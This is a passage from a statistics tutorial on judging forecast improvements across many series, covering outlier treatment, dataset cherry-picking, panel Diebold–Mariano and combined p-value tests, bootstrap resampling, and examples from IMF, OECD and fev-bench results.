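Trimming removes a fixed share of series from each end of the ranking before averaging, and the median is its most extreme form. Trimming protects the average from recording errors and freak results, but it also discards real successes and failures. If a new method occasionally fails badly, a trimmed average may leave out the series that a user needs to know about.

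Clipping replaces ratios outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. *WhatIf-Bench* uses the same limits as fev-bench, 0.01 and 100, which leave series 1's ratio unchanged. Narrower limits reduce its influence.

The limits should be reciprocals of each other, like 0.8 and 1.25. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* used 0.01 and 10, so improvements counted up to a hundredfold but deteriorations only up to tenfold.

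Tea Leaves and *Learning What to Share* (2026) both give each group of series equal weight. *Learning What to Share* tests small add-ons to existing neural forecasting models and averages the results within each of eleven datasets before averaging across datasets. Equal group weights can make the average depend even more on a few series. If series 1 were the only industrial product in the example and the other nine were groceries, weighting the two groups equally would raise the geometric mean skill from 4.2% to 22%.

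Reporting the groups separately is often more informative. *WhatIf-Bench* asks models to forecast how a system responds to an event, such as a change in a building's heating settings. Half of its tests repeat an event from the series' history, and the other half use more extreme settings than any in the history. Linear regression has an overall skill of 26%, with 49% on repeated events and −7% on new ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model overall, scores 85% on repeated events and 50% on new ones. For someone planning for unprecedented conditions, only the scores on new events are relevant.

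Subgroup results should include the cases where the method made forecasts worse. *Learning What to Share* reports that one version of its method increased the MSE by 7.3% on a dataset of electricity transformer readings at the longest horizon, with an increase in all three training runs. Readers with similar data would not learn this from an average.

### Choosing the remedy or the data afterwards

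An evaluator who chooses the treatment after seeing the results can pick whichever one gives the preferred answer. In the ten-series example, defensible choices could give anything from −1% to 38%. The evaluator should therefore fix the treatment of extreme ratios, the weights and the subgroups before seeing the results, as with the rule for zero-error baselines. An evaluator who later thinks of a better rule can still report its result alongside the result under the original rule.

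Subgroups offer even more choice, and searching them for a significant improvement produces false positives, just as testing many series does. The definition of a group can also leak information from the test period. If an evaluator defines "volatile products" by their sales in the test period, the group will contain products on which the baseline happened to do badly. Islam and Mohammed avoided this by reclassifying each customer at every forecast origin using only earlier data. They also grouped customers by size using only data from before the first origin.

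Researchers also choose which datasets to test their models on. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this choice could matter. The study ran 13 forecasting models on a broad collection of standard datasets, then looked for small subsets that would make each model look good. Published studies of such models typically use three to six datasets.

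| Datasets chosen | Models that could rank first | Models that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | | 77% |

Depending on which four datasets are chosen, six of the 13 models could rank first. Some models benefit more than others from a favourable choice. Informer, a neural network for long series, could come first on a selection of up to five datasets, although it ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. Exponential smoothing tied with a neural network for the best median rank and was the more consistent of the two.

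These percentages are a worst case, since each model gets the subset that suits it best. They show how much selection could flatter a model, not how often researchers select datasets this way. Roque and colleagues include accidental selection in their definition of cherry-picking, because an unrepresentative set of datasets misleads readers whatever the motive. They estimate that the risk of naming the wrong model as best falls by about 40% when models are tested on six datasets instead of three.

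*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how the choice of datasets can make a useless method look good. Its example, a deliberately useless way to classify time series, throws away the first quarter of every series and then applies a standard distance measure. On 20 hand-picked datasets, this beat the same measure applied to whole series every time, but on the full archive it was clearly not an improvement. A reader who saw only the 20 results could not have known whether the datasets were chosen before or after the results were known. Using every dataset in a public collection, or naming the selection in advance, removes that doubt.

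### When a concentrated gain is worth having

A concentrated improvement can be real and valuable. If series 1 is a company's best-selling product, a 40% lower RMSE on it may be worth far more than a 4% improvement everywhere. The company can use the new method for that product and keep the baseline for the other nine. In the example, this reduces mean RMSE by 27.2% and gives a geometric mean skill of 5.0%, compared with 26.9% and 4.2% when the new method is used for all ten.

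This works only if the company can tell in advance which series will benefit. The best results in a test always include some luck. Suppose a new method and the baseline are equally good on 100 products, with independent errors, and an evaluator picks the ten products on which the new method did best over 12 months. The new method's geometric mean skill on those ten will be about 40% in that year and about zero in the next.

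Confirming the gain therefore requires new data:

1. Write down a rule for choosing series that uses only information available before the forecast, such as product type or the share of past months without sales.
2. Apply the rule to a later period, or to series that played no part in finding it.
3. Compare three options across all the new series: the baseline everywhere, the new method everywhere, and the new method only where the rule selects it.

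The third option has to beat the other two to justify the added complexity. Testing on a later period shows whether the gain lasts on the same series, while testing on other series shows whether the rule identifies a type of series or just describes the ones that happened to do well.

A model's gains can be concentrated in different groups of products on different datasets. *SPADE-S* (2025) compares a retail demand model with earlier models by their error in forecasting the 90th percentile of sales. On one dataset, it reports error reductions of 2.5% for slow-selling products, 5.5% for very slow ones and 10.1% for products with no sales. On a second, it highlights reductions of 10% to 15% for products with medium to very high sales. A retailer who read only the first result might have used the model only for slow sellers and missed the larger gains on products that sell more.

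A choice made in advance usually captures only part of the improvement possible with hindsight. Islam and Mohammed found that their company's rule for selecting a forecasting method achieved 55% of the improvement over doing nothing that choosing with hindsight would have given, and 65% on a public set of retail series.

*ROAR* (2026), which corrects forecasts using similar past episodes, shows why it is hard to choose corrections as well in advance as in hindsight. In one existing system of this kind, at least one of the past episodes gave a better forecast than the original model in 46% of cases. But in 17% of all cases, the system made the forecast worse even though a better candidate was available. *ROAR*'s method learns from training data how strongly to apply each correction, using information available at the time of the forecast, such as how uncertain the original model is and how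 much the past episodes disagree. It is then tested on separate datasets without further adjustment, and a rule for choosing series needs to be tested the same way.

A large gain on a few series takes less data to confirm than a small one. If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, confirming a 40% improvement takes about 26 independent forecasts, using the same calculation as the earlier table of required test lengths. For series 1, that is a little over two years of monthly data, compared with more than 22 years for a 10% improvement.

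## Testing the average improvement

An average improvement over many series can still be due to chance. With many series, there are several possible null hypotheses, so the evaluator has to choose one before testing the improvement.

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| No average difference | The method is better or worse on average | Panel Diebold–Mariano test, t-test on log error ratios |
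| No difference on any series | The forecasts differ on at least one series | Holm's procedure, combined p-values, Wald test |
| No difference on at least one series | The forecasts differ on every series | Single-series tests that must all reject |

A company that wants one forecasting method for all its products usually needs to test whether the average difference between methods is zero. This test can miss large differences on individual series, because they cancel out if a method is better on half the series and worse by the same amount on the other half.

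To show that a method is better on every series, the evaluator tests each series separately and makes the claim only if all the tests reject. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because if the method is no better on one of the series, the test on that series will prevent the claim at least 95% of the time. The drawback is low power. Ten independent tests with 80% power each will all reject only 11% of the time.

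### Combining p-values

To test whether accuracy differs on at least one series, an evaluator can combine the single-series p-values into one. Fisher's method sums −2 ln *p* over the series. If the tests are independent and the forecasts are equally accurate on all $k$ series, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. The ten p-values used earlier to illustrate Bonferroni and Holm give a sum of 63.5 and an overall p-value of about two in a million.

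Fisher's method is not valid when the series are correlated. If ten series are copies of one another and each test has a p-value of 0.10, the method gives a combined p-value of 0.0008, although there is only one independent result.

Spreng and Urga (2022), in *Combining p-values for Multivariate Predictive Ability Testing*, propose a combination that is valid under any dependence:

$$P=\frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i^{-r}\right)^{1/r},\qquad r>1$$

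Small p-values make $P$ large. Vovk and Wang showed in 2020 that $\frac{r}{r-1}\times\frac{1}{P}$ is a valid overall p-value however the tests depend on one another. With $r=2$, the ten p-values give $P=101$ and an overall p-value of 0.020. Bonferroni gives a smaller value, 10 × 0.001 = 0.010, because one p-value is much smaller than the rest. If all ten were 0.007, Bonferroni would give 0.07 and the combined test would give 0.044, so combining helps when the evidence is spread over several series.

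The evaluator can also use a different test for each series, such as Clark–West where the models are nested and Diebold–Mariano elsewhere. Spreng and Urga's null hypothesis is equal accuracy on every series, so one very small p-value can be enough to reject it. If the p-values are two-sided, a rejection doesn't show which forecast is better. Spreng and Urga call their method an intersection-union test, although statisticians usually use that name for tests that reject only when every component test rejects.

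### The panel Diebold–Mariano test

A panel is a set of series observed over the same dates. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, extend the Diebold–Mariano test to panels. With an added step that puts the series on a common scale, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the loss differential for every series at every date.
2. Divide it by the baseline's typical squared error on that series, preferably from before the test period.
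3. Average the results across series at each date.
4. Apply the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test to this single series of averages.

Qu and colleagues leave out the second step, so their test compares pooled squared errors and gives the most weight to series with large errors.

Here is an example with three products and six monthly forecasts, each made one month ahead. The loss differentials are already scaled.

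| Month | Product A | Product B | Product C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| February | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| March | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| April | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| May | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| June | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The monthly averages have a mean of 0.2, so the method reduced squared error by a fifth of the baseline's typical level. Their standard deviation is 0.33, which makes the standard error 0.33/√6, or 0.134. If there is no autocorrelation, the t-statistic is 1.49 and the p-value is 0.20. Treating the 18 individual values as independent would give a t-statistic of 2.18 and a p-value of 0.04, which is misleading because the values for different products tend to rise and fall together from month to month.

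Averaging across series before testing accounts for this correlation, whatever its form, because the standard error then depends only on how much the averages vary from month to month. It also means that a test over 12 months has 12 observations, whether it covers ten products or 10,000.

### Why 100 series can be worth three

Suppose the loss differentials of $k$ series have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of $c$. The average across series is then only as precise as an average over this many independent series:

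$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

| Pairwise correlation | 10 series | 100 series | 1,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 series carry about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and adding another 900 hardly helps because the effective number can never exceed $1/c$. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a plot, halves the information in 100 series.

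As with autocorrelation, the correlation that matters is between the loss differentials. It arises when an unexpected event, such as a recession, gives the same forecast the lower loss on many series.

If an evaluator ignores a correlation of 0.3 among 100 series, the standard error will be 5.5 times too small. A test at the 5% level will then reject a true null hypothesis about 72% of the time.

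*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2024) reports similar error rates in simulations where common shocks affected all series. The table compares a test that assumes the series are independent with one that averages across series first. Both tests have a nominal level of 5%, and the two forecasts are equally accurate on every series.

| Series | Dates | Rejections, assuming independence | Rejections, averaging first |
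|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 48.0% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 48.5% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 79.9% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 80.0% | 4.7% |

More dates don't help the test that assumes independence, and more series make it worse. The other test's remaining inaccuracy comes from using the normal distribution with only ten dates. When Akgun and colleagues used a t distribution instead, as in the example with three products, the rejection rate stayed between 3.9% and 6.1%, even with some heavy-tailed errors. When they simulated series correlated only with their neighbours, the test that assumes independence rejected less often, 10% to 14% of the time.

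### Autocorrelation and groups of series

Averaging across series doesn't remove dependence over time. Qu and colleagues simulated 50 series over 50 dates with an autocorrelation of 0.8 in the forecast errors. The panel test with Bartlett weights rejected a true null hypothesis 25% of the time.

One suggestion is to divide the dates into a few long blocks, average the loss differentials within each block, and run a t-test on the block averages. With five blocks of ten dates, the false positive rate in the same simulation was 5.5%. The t-test has only four degrees of freedom, so its statistic must exceed 2.78 instead of 1.96.

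The same calculation works with groups of series, such as regions, in place of blocks of dates. But groups affected by the same shocks aren't independent. In another simulation, a shock affected all ten groups, and the test's false positive rate was 27% to 30%. Removing the estimated correlation between the groups before testing brought the rate back to about 5%.

Qu and colleagues present these as tests of equal accuracy within every block or group. Akgun and colleagues object that the statistic still depends on the overall average. If a method is better in one group and worse by the same amount in another, the average improvement is near zero, and the large difference between the groups increases the standard error. In their simulations of this case, the test's power fell towards zero as the sample grew.

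Their alternative is a Wald test, which squares and combines the group averages after allowing for their variances and correlations, so gains and losses can't cancel. It reliably detected the opposite differences in large samples, but it needs a long test period because the number of correlations to estimate grows with the square of the number of groups. In simulations by Qu and colleagues with ten groups, 50 dates and moderate autocorrelation, it rejected a true null hypothesis about 55% of the time. Combining p-values is safer for a long list of series.

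### Testing forecasts by the IMF and the OECD

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts economic growth and inflation every April and October, for the current year and the next. Qu and colleagues compared its forecasts for 1990 to 2019 with those from Consensus Economics surveys, for about 85 countries. They also compared the next-year forecasts with those from an autoregressive model fitted to each country. The table shows their panel Diebold–Mariano statistics. Positive values mean the IMF's forecasts were more accurate on average.

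| IMF forecast | Growth, against Consensus | Inflation, against Consensus | Growth, against the model | Inflation, against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year, April | 0.98 | 2.08 | 1.45 | 6.56 |
| Next year, October | 0.49 | 1.83 | 2.45 | 6.63 |
| Current year, April | 0.93 | 3.66 | | |
| Current year, October | 0.00 | 2.79 | | |

The IMF's current-year inflation forecasts were significantly better than the survey's, but its growth forecasts were not. The comparison with the autoregressive model understates how well the IMF did, because the model used the previous year's outcome before a real forecaster would have known it.

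Because the squared errors are not scaled, countries with volatile inflation could account for much of the result. In advanced economies alone, the IMF's inflation forecasts were not significantly better than the survey's. Its current-year forecasts showed the clearest gains in Latin America, the former Soviet states, and a combined group of developing countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Qu and colleagues see this as a sign of the IMF's special expertise in less developed economies.

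The choice of null hypothesis matters for the IMF's October growth forecasts. Their average difference from the survey is almost zero, with a test statistic of 0.00. But a test based on the largest advantage in any one country, adjusted for the number of countries, gives a p-value of 0.01, so the IMF was probably better than the survey in at least one country.

One of the study's tests provides weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. It divides the years into three periods, before, during and after the global financial crisis, and compares the sum of the three average differences with the sums obtained by flipping their signs. For growth forecasts against the autoregressive model, the p-value is 0.00, which Qu and colleagues call "very strong evidence". But with three periods, the p-value is zero whenever all three averages have the same sign, which would happen a quarter of the time if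 the forecasts were equally accurate.

Akgun and colleagues compared the IMF with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on next-year growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The OECD published its forecasts in June, two months after the IMF. Averaged over countries and years, the OECD's MSE was only 0.009 squared percentage points higher, with a p-value of about 0.97. The IMF's forecasts were slightly more accurate for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and the OECD's were slightly more accurate for the other countries, but a Wald test on the two groups showed no significant difference.

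That small average hides large differences between countries. The OECD's MSE was 2.1 lower than the IMF's for Greece and 2.0 higher for Luxembourg. Only four countries had differences significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about three. With 19 annual forecasts per country, the tests had little power to detect anything but large differences. The average is also imprecise, because the published statistic implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 and so a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.4.

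They also compared IMF inflation forecasts for 127 countries with persistence. Persistence had a slightly but significantly lower absolute error, mainly before the financial crisis. With squared errors, the difference was not significant in the tests that allow for correlation. IMF forecasts can therefore be much more accurate than an autoregressive model in one study and no better than persistence in another, though the two studies also cover different countries.

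### Several horizons at once

The four rows of IMF results are also tests of related forecasts, and an evaluator can test them jointly, as with several series.

Spreng and Urga's formula combines the p-values to test for a difference at any horizon. With $r=2$, the four inflation comparisons with the survey give an overall p-value of about 0.002, which is strong evidence against equal accuracy at all four horizons. The four growth comparisons give a p-value of 1. The method suits these comparisons well because many of the same surprises affect forecasts of the same year made at different times.

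To test the average improvement over horizons, the evaluator averages the loss differentials across horizons for each forecast origin and runs the Diebold–Mariano test on the resulting series. The losses need scaling here too, because errors usually grow with the horizon and the longest horizon would otherwise dominate the average. The standard error must allow for autocorrelation up to at least lag h − 1, where h is the longest horizon.

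A claim that the method is better at every horizon requires the test at each horizon to reject the null hypothesis. When the method's inflation forecasts are compared with the survey's, the two-sided p-value for the October forecasts of the next year is 0.07. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore doesn't support the claim, although a one-sided test would.

### Treating the series as the sample

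Evaluators often have a single error ratio for each series and no record of the errors at each date. They can then treat the series as a random sample and test whether the typical log error ratio is zero:

$$t=\frac{\overline{\ln r}}{s/\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $\overline{\ln r}$ is the average log ratio and $s$ is the standard deviation of the log ratios across series. In the ten-series table, the average is −0.043 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the t-statistic is −0.83 and the p-value is about 0.43. Converted back from logs, the 95% interval for the geometric mean skill is −8% to 15%.

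A larger gain on series 1 would not have made the result significant, because it would have raised the standard deviation along with the average, and the t-statistic could never have gone much beyond −1. A single outlier can therefore make the average improvement large without making the t-test significant.

The sign test applies the earlier coin-toss calculation to series instead of months. The method improved three series, worsened six and left one unchanged. Without the unchanged series, the p-value is 0.51. Improving all ten series by just 1% would give a p-value of 0.002.

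The Wilcoxon signed-rank test falls between these two. It ranks the log ratios by size, ignoring signs, and compares the ranks of the improvements with those of the losses. Series 1 gets the highest rank, 9, however large its gain. The ranks of the three improvements add up to 16 and those of the six losses to 29, which gives a p-value of about 0.46. The test assumes that the log ratios are symmetric around their centre, which a few very large gains would violate.

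For comparisons of many methods, machine-learning researchers often use rank tests that Janez Demšar recommended in 2006. They rank the methods on each series and average the ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would allow. If they do, the Nemenyi test treats two of $M$ methods as different when their average ranks differ by at least

$$q\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6k}}$$

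where $q$ depends on $M$ and the significance level. This controls the family-wise error rate over all pairs of methods. Shchur and colleagues note that the Nemenyi test is often conservative and gives only a yes-or-no answer, without the size of the difference.

All these tests assume that the series are independent. If 1,000 weather stations share one mild winter that suits the new method, the sign test's p-value will be tiny even though the evidence comes from a single winter.

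### Resampling dates or series

A bootstrap can show how uncertain the average skill score is, but the meaning of its interval depends on what the evaluator resamples.

Resampling dates shows whether the improvement is likely to hold for the same series in another period. The evaluator draws blocks of dates for all series together, as for the confidence bands, and recalculates the average skill. For the 1,000 stations, the evaluator would need many winters, because a single winter provides no variation between winters to resample.

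Resampling series shows whether the improvement is likely to hold for other series of the same kind in the same period. The evaluator draws as many series as in the original collection, with repeats allowed, and keeps each one's full history. In the ten-series table, 35% of resamples leave out series 1, and most of those show a small loss. The interval therefore includes zero, so the evaluator can see that the improvement may not hold for other series, even without a separate check for influential series.

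A retailer that will use a method next year on the products it already sells needs the interval from resampling dates. A software company that will sell the method to new customers must allow for both new series and new periods. It can draw both series and blocks of dates in each resample, though this tends to make the interval somewhat too wide.

Related series should be resampled together. If 100 products come from ten suppliers, and results for products from the same supplier have a correlation of 0.5, the average is only as precise as one from about 18 independent products. Resampling products one at a time would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Resampling whole suppliers, with all of their products, accounts for the correlation, though the interval is still rough with only ten suppliers. Zhao and colleagues likewise resample related training runs together in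 Tea Leaves.

### fev-bench: testing over 100 tasks

fev-bench, the collection of 100 forecasting tasks described at the start, is a good example of resampling over the equivalent of series. The tasks come from seven areas: energy, retail, cloud computing, economics, health, transport and nature. In 46 of them, the forecaster also receives other information, such as prices or promotions.

Shchur and colleagues score forecasts of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The outcome should fall below the 90% quantile nine times out of ten, so the penalty for an outcome above it is nine times the penalty for one the same distance below. They divide these penalties by the average past change from one season to the next, average the results within each task, and then calculate the geometric mean skill. They also score single-value forecasts by absolute error.

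| Model | Win rate | Skill, quantiles | Skill, single values | Skill, quantiles, areas weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 45.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 30.0% | 41.7% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% | 29.8% | 39.7% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 39.9% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 20.6% |
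| Statistical combination | 45.5% | 20.7% | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To compare two models, Shchur and colleagues use the bootstrap described at the start, resampling tasks 1,000 times and keeping both models' errors on each task together. They calculate 95% intervals for the first model's skill relative to the second and for the share of tasks on which the first model wins, where 50% would mean no advantage.

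Chronos-2 is clearly ahead of all the other models. Its skill against TiRex, converted from the scores in the table, is about 8%. TiRex has a skill of only 0.7% against TimesFM-2.5, and TimesFM-2.5 is ahead on single-value forecasts, so second place is undecided. On a selection of 20 tasks meant to represent the full set, TabPFN-TS moves from fourth place to second on quantile skill.

A Nemenyi test would not find a significant difference even between the top two models, Chronos-2 and TiRex. With 21 models and 100 tasks, average ranks must differ by about 3.1, which corresponds to 16 percentage points of win rate, and Chronos-2 leads TiRex by eight. The Nemenyi test is stricter than the bootstrap intervals partly because it corrects for comparing all 210 pairs of models. But the claim that Chronos-2 beats every other model needs no correction, because all 20 of its comparisons must be significant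 for the claim to hold.

Energy has 26 tasks and nature only five, so the average could mostly reflect how well models forecast energy data. Shchur and colleagues checked this by giving each area the same total weight, which makes a nature task count about five times as much as an energy task. The top three models stayed in the same order, but Toto-1.0 moved just ahead of TabPFN-TS, and the statistical combination moved ahead of CatBoost. Weighting data frequencies equally, from minutes to years, also left the top three unchanged.

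The tasks are weighted equally, but they aren't independent. The retail data from the M5 forecasting competition appear as daily, weekly and monthly tasks, and one set of electricity transformer readings appears at four frequencies. A model that forecasts one version well will probably do well on the others. Because the bootstrap draws these tasks separately, its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Drawing all versions of a dataset together would better test whether Chronos-2's lead would hold on new data.
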